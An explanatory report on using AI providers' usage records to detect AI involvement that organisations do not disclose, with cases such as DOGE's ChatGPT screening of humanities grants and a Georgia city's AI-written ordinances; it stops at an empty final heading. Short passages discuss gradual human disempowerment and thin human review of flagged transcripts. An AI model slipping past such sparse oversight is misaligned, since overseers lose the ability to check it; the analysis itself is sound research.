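# AI providers' usage records as evidence of AI involvement that deployers do not disclose

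## Why measure AI use from the provider's side

Providers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that run large AI models and serve them to customers over the internet. Deployers are the firms, public bodies and people that use those models. Whenever a deployer's staff or software uses a model, the request goes to computers outside the deployer's control, which can log the input and output text, the time, the account and the product. Engineers call these usage records telemetry.

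Providers have begun to publish statistics drawn from their records. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced a tool in which a model labels conversations and human analysts see only the totals. The paper gave results for a million chats with Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and three outside research groups used it to run their own studies in spring 2026. Such access is still rare, and Anthropic describes data on real-world AI use as "concentrated in a handful of labs".

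Most of the figures published from providers' usage records concern what people use AI for. The same records might also show whether an organisation relies on AI more than it admits. Surveys, public registers and disclosure rules all depend on what deployers report, and deployers leave a good deal out. Providers log usage whether or not the deployer discloses it.

### A ministry that signs what a model decides

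Imagine a ministry that rules on applications for a disability allowance. Officials used to read each file and write a decision. Now the case software sends the file to a language model, which applies the benefit rules and returns "grant" or "refuse" with a page of reasons. The official has forty files to clear by the end of the day, so she skims the reasons, perhaps makes a small edit, and signs. The letter goes out under her name, the law still gives the decision to an official, and the ministry's entry in the public register describes the software as drafting support. Nobody has quite lied, but the model's answer determined whether the applicant got the allowance.

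The ministry is invented, but courts and campaigners have documented most elements of the example. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a US federal court ruling, describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit, chose which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short grant descriptions and used a standard prompt to ask whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox never told ChatGPT what he meant by DEI. He combined its answers with ratings by the endowment's own staff to make the final lists. The endowment's acting chairman received those lists without knowing that ChatGPT had written the rationales. More than 1,400 grants were cancelled. The judge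 found that the DOGE officials held the decisive authority, so ChatGPT did not make the decision alone, but its answers were used in making it.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that Britain's Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision. One summarises the case and the other searches policy documents. Claimants do not learn that the tools were used, and the ministry's subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Neither tool is meant to decide the outcome, but an official who works from a summary sees the case as the summary presents it.

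### Small delegations that add up

An applicant who is refused an allowance has an interest in knowing who refused it, but there is also a larger reason to measure AI use. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing it. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need people to pay taxes and staff offices, where they apply the rules with some discretion and sometimes refuse an order. A model that does an official's thinking more cheaply slightly reduces that dependence. Every office that adopts one has a sound local reason, and offices that hold back fall behind. Losing influence in one domain also makes it harder for people to defend their influence in the others. In the extreme case, citizens still vote and politicians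 still "ostensibly make the decisions", but the substance of those decisions comes from elsewhere.

On this account, the disability ministry's delegation is one of a great many. It is hard to notice because everything on paper stays the same, including the statute, the job title and the signature. Kulveit and colleagues therefore ask for ways to detect and quantify lost influence. Their candidate measures include the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the role of AI in legal processes and policy formation, but they offer no method for measuring either.

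Not everyone accepts the larger story. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes "accumulated delegation" seriously as a route to permanent disempowerment, but only if people both depend on AI and have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Some incentives also discourage delegation. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) draws on earlier work in which a manager may keep a decision away from a more accurate AI system because handing it over would weaken the staff's incentive to exercise judgement. Measurement would help to settle these disputes about how much delegation is happening, how fast, and whether anyone can reverse it, so it is nearly as useful to sceptics as to people who accept the larger story.

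Where companies measure how much work they delegate to AI, the share can rise quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which show Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and human staff read about 50.

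### Drafting, advising, deciding

"The ministry uses AI" could mean three different things. The model may draft, writing up a decision the official has already made. It may advise, assessing the case and making a proposal that the official weighs. Or it may decide, with its answer settling the outcome whatever the formal procedure is.

Drafting leaves the clearest trace because the request already contains the outcome, as in "write a refusal on these grounds" or "make this letter friendlier". Much official use looks like this. Two newsrooms obtained ChatGPT logs from cities in Washington state and found mostly mundane uses, such as debugging code, summarising meeting notes and softening emails, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

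When a model drafts a policy, though, it can also supply the rules. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) examined the 1,974 conversations in the ChatGPT history of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia. According to the summary in AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), an anti-discrimination policy came out of a single prompt and passed four days later, unchanged except for contact details. Nobody told the council before it voted that AI had written the policy. Spell says that every ordinance gets human review and that the city will use a text as written if it needs no editing. In this case, the rules as well as the wording came from the model. The chat log alone could not have established this, because it took a comparison with the council's papers to show that the rules had passed unchanged.

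Providers' records also show when users ask for advice and what the AI answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a scale for grading conversations by how far the user hands over decisions. In a typical conversation graded "moderate", the user asks "what should I do" three or more times and gets specific actions back, with little help in thinking the choice through. The ministry's software would never produce a conversation like that, but its template requires the answer "grant" or "refuse", which shows sooner that the decision is being handed to the AI.

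A provider's log is not enough to establish who decides. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided, and *From Automation to Augmentation* applies the distinction to work with AI. The ministry's official has kept her formal authority but given up real authority. She gave it up after the reply reached her screen, where the provider could not see what she did with it. Official categories can miss this too. The Australian government's scheme, reproduced in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), puts AI that makes a recommendation to a human decision maker in the same category as AI that decides without human intervention. The ministry could honestly choose that category without disclosing who decides.

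How often officials depart from the model's answer is a weak test of whether they are making the decisions, because high agreement may just mean the advice is good. Heads of the humanities endowment used to accept more than 90% of its advisory council's recommendations, according to testimony that McMahon quotes, because they trusted the peer review behind them. It is more informative to look at what officials do when the model is wrong. Suppose it gets 500 of 10,000 files wrong in ways a careful reader would spot. Officials who overturn 400 of those errors are making the decisions, while officials who overturn 10 are just signing off on the model's answers. Yet if they change nothing else, the two groups' overall agreement rates are 96% and 99.9%, which look much alike. Measuring how many errors officials overturn requires the ministry's outcomes and an independent view of the right answers,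 and a provider has neither.

The evidence a provider could see is circumstantial. Requests might arrive for the entire caseload, in a fixed yes-or-no format, with no follow-up questions. A second request might be for a letter that matches the first recommendation. If the model works as an agent, acting through other software with little supervision, the log may even contain the command that issues the letter. These records are good reason for suspicion and for asking the ministry to produce the rest of the evidence.

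### The path of a request

When a ministry official clicks "assess" on a benefits file, the case software, which the ministry bought from an outside firm, puts the file into a template with the benefit rules and the required form of answer. The software may send this to a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, where customers rent access to models from several developers, or directly to the model's provider. If it uses a platform, the model may run on the platform's own machines. The reply returns by the same route.

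| Party | What it can record | What its own records lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The file, the time between opening and signing, the outcome, any appeal | The wording of the template, unless the software firm reveals it |
| Application maker | The template, the model's reply, the official's login, edits inside the software | Anything officials do outside the software |
| Cloud platform | The request and reply if its settings allow, the customer's account, time and volume | Often the individual official, and what became of the reply |
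| Provider | The same as the platform when requests come to it directly, otherwise whatever the platform passes on | Often the organisation behind an application, and the outcome |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar chain. It defines "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It calls the company that operates a model and serves it to users the "deployer", a word that elsewhere usually means the organisation using the system, such as the ministry. The paper notes that this company can see inputs and outputs because it runs the system, but may choose not to collect or store them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, unlike human agents. An official who rubber-stamps a colleague's view, for example, leaves no comparable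 record.

Who holds the text depends on the contract. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, prompts and outputs of the company's most capable models are stored for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic holds them when the customer buys from it directly, and Amazon or Google holds them when the customer uses Bedrock or Google's cloud. Microsoft does not share prompts sent to OpenAI models on its platform with OpenAI, though it may store flagged ones for its own reviewers. For many models, a customer can also have "zero data retention", under which no one keeps the text after the reply is sent.

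These terms can change within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now lists that sharing setting as legacy in *Data retention* and states that it shares no content with model developers. AWS keeps the prompts and outputs itself, for up to 30 days with Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

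### The argument and its three conditions

Deployers sometimes explain why they don't disclose their use of AI. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had written all of it. Councilman Ramiro Rosário revealed this a few days after the ordinance took effect because he wanted to start a debate. He told the Associated Press that if he had revealed it earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote" (quoted in Slashdot's *Brazilian City Enacts an Ordinance That Was Secretly Written By ChatGPT*). The disability ministry, which faces refused applicants and their lawyers, has the same reason to stay silent but no reason to disclose its use of AI later.

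In the Brazilian, Georgian and humanities cases, the evidence came from the deployer's side, and none of it came from OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. Rosário admitted using ChatGPT. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts how a reporter got Spell's chats through a public records request. The use of ChatGPT on the grants emerged from documents that the government had to hand over in a lawsuit. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has published those documents.

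Providers keep records of AI use that deployers have a motive to hide. A ministry can word its register entry as it likes, but it cannot get an answer from a hosted model without sending a request to the machine that hosts it. Tax offices similarly take wage figures from employers instead of relying on each employee's memory. If the same approach works for AI, usage records would be a concealment-resistant indicator, a measure that the party with something to hide cannot easily distort. This depends on three conditions.

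1. The request passes through the provider. A ministry that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers sends the provider nothing.
2. Provider and deployer are separate parties with different interests. At the AI companies that Pistillo and colleagues studied, the two are the same company, which then holds both the record and any motive to hide it.
3. The provider tells someone. That could be a court asking about one ministry, a regulator, outside researchers, or the public by way of published totals.

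## What users, firms and governments disclose about their AI use

Providers' records are useful because deployers' own accounts leave out some AI use. How much they leave out depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question. Some omissions look like concealment but happen because people forget, or because a form has no box for the use in question. Some people and companies also claim to use more AI than they do.

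### Students and their peers

Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. They asked each student the same questions about their own use of AI and about other students' use. Psychologists call this indirect questioning. People who won't admit to something themselves may still be frank about their peers, so their answers about peers can give some indication of actual behavior. About 60% of the students said they used AI, and about 90% said their peers did. The typical answer for a peer was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for oneself was zero to one.

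The researchers then showed these results to other undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. Many mentioned shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas estimated the true figure at about 90%, but said nobody could be sure without a record of what students did on their computers.

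The researchers acknowledge that students may instead be overestimating how much their peers use AI, as they have long overestimated how much other students drink, a comparison The Hechinger Report draws. The wording of the question may also contribute to the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students believed that the *average student* on campus uses AI. If six in ten students use it, then the average student does, and every well-informed respondent would say so. On that wording, the 90% is not an estimate of how many students use AI, and the 30-point gap could appear even if everyone told the truth. The gap in days per week is harder to explain this way, although it still compares students' reports of their own use with their guesses about others.

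A list experiment estimates how many people do something sensitive without asking anyone to admit to it or guess about their peers. Researchers give one group a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true. Another group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.40 true statements and the second 1.54, then about 14% of people must have counted the sensitive one. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that students hide AI cheating when researchers ask about it directly.

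Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found a different result among research participants. In July 2026 they recruited 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Of the 504 who were asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a Prolific study. The list experiment, with the other 1,996, put the share at 14.2%, but the difference is not statistically significant.

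These workers may have had little to hide, or the list may not have made them feel safer. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of how people shade their answers to look good, warns that indirect methods can confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive. Indirect methods also don't help when people misjudge their own behaviour. A researcher behind a US study of student cheating said in an interview with Kapoor that its figures were conservative because students could report forbidden AI use only if they recognised that it was forbidden.

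### Answers checked against logs

Sehgal and colleagues also examined the behavior of a separate group of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. These workers had donated their chat histories and their records of 712,930 study submissions. The researchers matched the chats to the submissions by time and had an AI model label the chats that overlapped. By this measure, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT for help with at least one study.

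The 68.4% can't be compared directly with the survey's 11%, because the groups differ. Only about 63% of the people surveyed said they used ChatGPT weekly. If the donors were typical of weekly users, and nobody else ever used AI on a study, about 43% of the survey sample should have said yes (0.63 × 0.684), nearly four times the share that did.

Much of the remaining gap may come from counting anyone who had *ever* used AI. The workers in the log sample had submitted about 1,750 studies each on average, and ChatGPT's help appeared in 1% of all submissions. Someone who pasted in one awkward question two years ago may well have forgotten it. Labelling errors could also inflate the count. If the labelling model wrongly marked just one submission in a thousand, a worker with 1,750 submissions and no AI help would have a more than 80% chance of being counted as a user. The labels were checked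 against human judgement on only 100 submissions, too few to rule out an error rate that low. Only 13.5% of the workers had help on at least 2% of their submissions, close to the share of survey respondents who reported any. Regular users may be reporting their use while occasional users are not, but the data cannot confirm this because the survey respondents and the workers who donated their logs were different people.

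*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because its self-reports and usage logs come from the same students. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States spent up to 35 minutes learning about a topic and writing an essay on it. The researchers let some of them use AI and gave those students ChatGPT accounts whose logs the researchers could read afterwards. About a week later, the students reported what they had used AI for.

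| Purpose | Share of students, from ChatGPT logs | Share of students, from their own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

Students were fairly accurate about whether they had used AI at all. Permission to use it raised usage by 66 percentage points in the logs and by 61 in the self-reports. They were much less accurate about using it to draft text. The self-reported figure for drafting is about two-fifths below the logged one, while the figure for explanations is less than a fifth below. The researchers had expressly allowed AI, so these students had no punishment to fear. Some will have forgotten, and some of the difference may come from the language model that sorted the chats into categories. But forgetting would not obviously affect reports of drafting more than reports of explanations, and students have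 more reason to feel awkward about drafting. An official at the disability ministry who answered in the same way would admit to using AI but understate how much of the decision letter it wrote.

Disclosure also depends on the setting. At the end of a survey, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked participants whether they had used AI to fill it out, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On Prolific, nobody said yes. On MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, 38.8% did, most of whom had already revealed their AI use through copy-and-paste behaviour. Some of the others may have been clicking at random, so an admission of AI use can be false.

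### Reasons to hide AI use, and to exaggerate it

People who keep quiet about using AI often have good reason to expect a penalty for disclosing it. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) summarises research in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, published by Atlassian, which sells workplace software, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 US office workers. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project when that colleague disclosed AI use, even though the work was identical. Atlassian also reports that about three-quarters of workers are open with managers and peers about using AI, but this figure is self-reported.

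AI use often goes undisclosed without anyone lying, because nobody asks about it. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, the most common policy, followed by 16 of them (39%), was to tell a client about AI use only if the client raised the subject.

Making AI use visible can change how much people use it, as well as what they admit. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images. Each gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch. They all knew that an evaluator, instructed to look for accuracy, would help choose who got better-paid work later. Workers whose evaluator saw only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. Those whose evaluator also saw how often they switched did so in 26.2% of cases, and their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%.

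The workers' fears were realistic. When Almog later asked some of them to rate one another, three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. If usage records are published organisation by organisation, and officials know that outsiders will see how often they consult a model, some will consult it less, including in cases where it would have caught a mistake.

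Where employers want their staff to use AI, workers who feel they ought to be using it may instead overstate how much they do, as Imas points out. The evidence on workers is thin. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* cites a survey in which 25% of workers admitted to exaggerating their AI skills, while 45% said they had used AI without telling a manager.

Companies have a stronger motive to exaggerate their AI use, because investors pay for AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about how they used AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud for telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contract workers in the Philippines made the purchases manually. Usage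 records can also expose false claims like these, because a company that says a named provider's model runs its business should be sending that provider many requests.

### What firms tell the Census Bureau

When a statistics office surveys firms, one person answers for the whole firm, and the results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses in its regular Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and roughly 10% said yes. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to roughly 17%. A furniture maker that used AI in accounting but not in its workshop could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

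A firm's answers can conflict even within a single questionnaire. TechInformed summarises a working paper by Census researchers, who used a set of extra AI questions from 2026. Some firms reported that their workers used generative AI for tasks but that the firm had not adopted AI, and others reported the reverse. The first combination makes sense if a manager thinks of AI as something the firm buys and so does not count a clerk's personal ChatGPT account. But the figures on workers also came from whoever filled in the form, so they miss any use that workers had not mentioned to that person.

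An adoption rate counts a firm once, however much it uses AI, so a firm that tries a chatbot for slogans counts the same as one that screens every job applicant with a model. Among firms with AI in at least one business function, 57% had it in three functions or fewer. A provider's enterprise records include the number of messages and active users, which can be used to distinguish light users from heavy ones, but they don't cover firms that buy from other providers.

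### Government registers

Public registers go further than surveys because disclosure is mandatory. US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The 2025 round lists 3,611 uses, about half of them deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That article puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop puts it at nearly 70%. Both calculations are correct, but the first starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 and the second from 2,133, the figure in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The 2025 total includes planned and retired uses, and it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

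Auditors keep finding gaps in government inventories of AI use. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in March 2026 that the federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had left some AI out of its inventory. One omission was the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials told the auditors they had not known that ID.me used AI. The IRS had also left out several tools that its criminal investigators use to gather information online. Officials said that the rules on commercial tools had been unclear, and that listing these tools might have revealed too much to outsiders. Thousands of other contract documents had not yet been checked for AI.

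A language-model provider's records would have filled only part of this gap. ID.me's checks include biometric identification, which need not involve a language model. Registers cover many such systems, as well as older statistical models that agencies run themselves, so a provider's records could supplement a register but not replace it.

Other agencies published their inventories late or left them incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration released its first inventory only in March 2026, and that agency officials could not determine why it had published none before. FedScoop reported that the agency had an internal list of 21 uses from 2024. Only five of the 20 inventories GAO reviewed from an early round were comprehensive. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, the Justice Department acknowledges that its list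 of 315 entries is incomplete because it withheld some information.

An agency can also follow the reporting rules and disclose very little. Under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB), agencies may report common uses of AI collectively, with a single entry for a use that occurs across many offices. Common uses include writing first drafts of documents and summarising long reports. Agencies must still report "high-impact" uses one by one, so how much they disclose depends heavily on which uses count as high-impact.

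That definition has narrowed since 2024, when the strictest reporting rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Now the AI's output must be "the principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses reported under both the old and new rules. Most kept their status, but agencies downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

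Under this test, the disability ministry could argue that the judgement of the official who signs every decision is the principal basis for it, and list the software as a tool for first drafts. If the ministry did report the software as high-impact, it would have to tell the public about testing, monitoring and appeals, but it might not do so. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information on risk.

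OMB's full list of fields for an inventory entry has none for how many cases a system handles or how often officials depart from its answers. A tool that staff tried twice gets one entry, the same as a tool that processes every application in the country. A provider's records would at least show the difference in volume. The inventory form does have a field for the vendor's name, so an auditor with doubts about an entry would know which company to approach.

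Brookings also notes that the inventories omit AI deployed through DOGE. The public therefore learned about ChatGPT's part in the cancelled humanities grants from a lawsuit, and future plaintiffs may find fewer records. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported on new guidance about which AI-related materials agencies should preserve. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies that create no records of their exchanges with AI effectively shield their decisions from oversight. If an agency keeps no copy of its prompts, the provider's copy may be the only one, and providers often delete theirs within weeks.

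Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, is much smaller. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024 and had published 59 records by May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). A later OECD page gives a count of 125, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* has since collected 136 records from 73 public bodies.

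The British government aimed to publish a record for every relevant tool in its departments by the end of 2025, and the OECD page reports that it succeeded. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded the public bodies attached to those departments. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions, for instance where a record could harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests. Outsiders can't tell what share of the government's tools the 136 records represent, because the departments drew up the list.

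### AI wording in published text

Detection software needs no cooperation from the writer. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 186,000 articles from the websites of about 1,500 US newspapers. The detector classed about 9% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. Of 100 such articles checked by hand, only five disclosed any use of AI. This is firmer evidence of non-disclosure than the student surveys, because it compares what publishers told readers with a measure the publishers did not control.

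*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated AI's share of the text in whole collections. Its method compares how often words appear in a collection with how often they appear in known human and AI writing, and finds the mixture that fits best. It cannot identify which individual documents involved AI. For late 2024, the paper estimated that AI had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases.

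The reliability of such figures depends on how often the software is wrong. In a test by Jabarian and Imas, which *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* cites, Pangram had almost no false alarms and missed almost no AI text, even when the testers had run that text through software designed to disguise it. In the Middlebury experiment, however, Pangram classed 6.6% of the text as AI-generated in essays by proctored students who were not allowed to use AI. Some may have cheated anyway, so the rate of false alarms was probably lower than 6.6%.

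Small differences in the false-positive rate matter. If Pangram wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, then about 1,700 of the roughly 16,700 articles it flagged in the newspaper study were false alarms. At 6.6%, about 12,000 would be false alarms, which is most of the flagged articles. For online research, Sehgal and colleagues list earlier estimates of AI assistance that range from 0% to 35%, partly because detection tools disagree and partly because the studies looked at different tasks.

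Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would find only wording that survives into the final text. The most common use of ChatGPT at Middlebury was to explain concepts, and a student who has understood an explanation can write it up in her own words. In the Prolific logs, about half of the AI-assisted submissions contained a rating, a multiple-choice answer or some other fixed response, and Prolific's detector screens only open-ended answers. The study organisers did not catch the AI use either, and approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came under instructions that plainly banned AI.

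Yes-or-no decisions are the hardest case for an AI-text detector, because the word "refuse" looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. Detectors can also mislead when a person made the decision. If an official studies a file, decides the case herself and then asks a model to write the letter, the detector will flag the whole letter even though the model had no part in the decision.

### A survey linked to usage records

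Anthropic asked a random sample of Claude users from April 2026 about work and AI, and linked their answers to its records of their usage between mid-May and early June through a system designed to protect privacy. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. People in computer and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of this group, compared with 4% of US employment.

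Anthropic asked survey respondents what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and called the answer "reported exposure". It compared this with "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that Anthropic sees people doing with Claude. The two measures were correlated across occupations, but reported exposure was consistently higher.

Respondents reported more AI exposure than the logs show, but they were asked what AI *could* do. An accountant may believe that Claude could prepare a whole tax return and still prepare every return herself. Her answer would raise reported exposure even though the logs would contain no such use. The gap therefore doesn't show that people are disclosing AI use that the logs miss, although Anthropic concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for".

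Anthropic also attributes the gap to two other factors: not everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks, and the survey reached people who use AI more than most. The comparison can't show whether people misstate their use, because it compares occupations rather than each person's answer with their own sessions, and Claude's logs don't include what respondents did with ChatGPT or Gemini.

Linking survey answers to sessions could serve that purpose if the survey asked different questions. Anthropic could ask the same people which tasks they had given Claude in the past month and how much of the result they had kept, then check the first answer against each person's sessions. That would repeat the Middlebury comparison on thousands of people at work. Anthropic could not check the second answer this way, because the log ends when Claude replies. The people most worth checking, such as an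 official who has told her ministry that she only uses AI for spelling, may be the least likely to fill in a survey from the company that holds their chats.

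## How providers classify conversations without reading them

Staff at a large provider could not read the millions of messages it receives every day, and users would not want them to. Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses a language model to read a sample of conversations and publishes only totals, but the two companies choose their categories differently. Anthropic Insights mostly derives its categories from the conversations themselves, while OpenAI sorts each message into a list of categories written in advance. An unexpected use of AI can therefore appear as its own category in Anthropic's results, but in OpenAI's it is counted under the nearest existing label or "other".

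### From one chat to a published category

Suppose the ministry's case software is down for a day, and an official pastes a disability file into her personal Claude account and asks whether to grant the allowance. Her chat could be counted in a published statistic through the process that Anthropic described in 2024 and updated in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

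Analysts begin with a random sample. Each conversation has the same chance of selection if they draw whole conversations, but long ones are more likely to be included if they draw individual replies by Claude and then keep one entry per conversation. Anthropic's 2024 figures on general use came from a sample of one million whole conversations from eight days in October. Each of the three outside groups in the spring 2026 pilot got a sample of about 250,000 conversations, all from people with individual accounts. To study one subject, analysts can first have Claude screen the sample with a yes-or-no question, as Anthropic did in 2024 to find conversations about US politics and voting.

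Claude then reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Some are open-ended, such as what task the user wants done. Others are multiple-choice or numeric, and ordinary software handles the simplest ones, such as counting messages. Under the 2024 instructions, Claude had to answer open-ended questions in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. For the official's chat, the answer might be "The user asked whether a disability benefit application met the eligibility rules," which already omits the ministry's name.

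Next, software turns each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Analysts set *k*, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send before it formed its own cluster.

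K-means assigns every answer to a cluster. The official's might land among thousands of others about disability benefits, most of them from conversations with people applying for one. To name the cluster, Claude gets 50 answers from inside it and the 50 nearest answers from outside, and writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description. The title here would probably be something like "Help with disability benefit applications". That would be accurate for nearly everyone in the cluster, but it would not show that an official had handed over her decision. Claude also groups the clusters under broader headings, which makes small uses even harder to see.

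The software drops any cluster below a minimum number of conversations or accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic's staff also read every description before the researchers received it. The staff redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. They also withheld all answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading descriptions.

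None of this costs much. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that a run on 100,000 conversations came to $48.81.

### OpenAI's fixed list

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages with a set of prompts that OpenAI has since reused for Signals, its public dataset on ChatGPT use. The first release of Signals covered 100,000 consumer messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, a tool removes personal details, and then a small model labels each message, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The model receives at most 5,000 characters of any message, or roughly 800 words. A benefits file can easily be longer than that, so if an official pastes one in before her question, the model may receive a medical history without the request.

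OpenAI labels each message as work or not work and gives it one of 24 topics. It also assigns each US message to one of 332 work activities from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. These activities include "Make legal decisions" and "Draft legislation or regulations", so the list covers the kinds of official use that registers may understate. But OpenAI merges rare activities into an "other" category for privacy. The classifier also records what the user is trying to accomplish, regardless of how much of the work the model does. An official's request to check her ruling could therefore get the same label as a request to write it.

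OpenAI also labels messages by intent, as "asking" if the user wants information or advice and as "doing" if the user wants the model to produce something. These labels don't correspond to whether the model is drafting, advising or deciding. "Should this claim succeed?" is asking and "Write the decision on this claim, with reasons" is doing, although the model may settle the outcome in both cases. "Write a refusal on these grounds" is also doing, but the official has already decided the outcome herself.

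A fixed list of categories lets analysts compare one month with the next. Anthropic warns that two runs of its clustering on the same data will produce different clusters, and it recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. Even with fixed categories, the results depend on the unit counted. Signals counts messages, and a work conversation can contain messages that look like chat. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the OpenAI paper's methods, describes giving the classifier a work conversation that ended on a casual remark, which the classifier labeled "not work".

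### Adding noise to the totals

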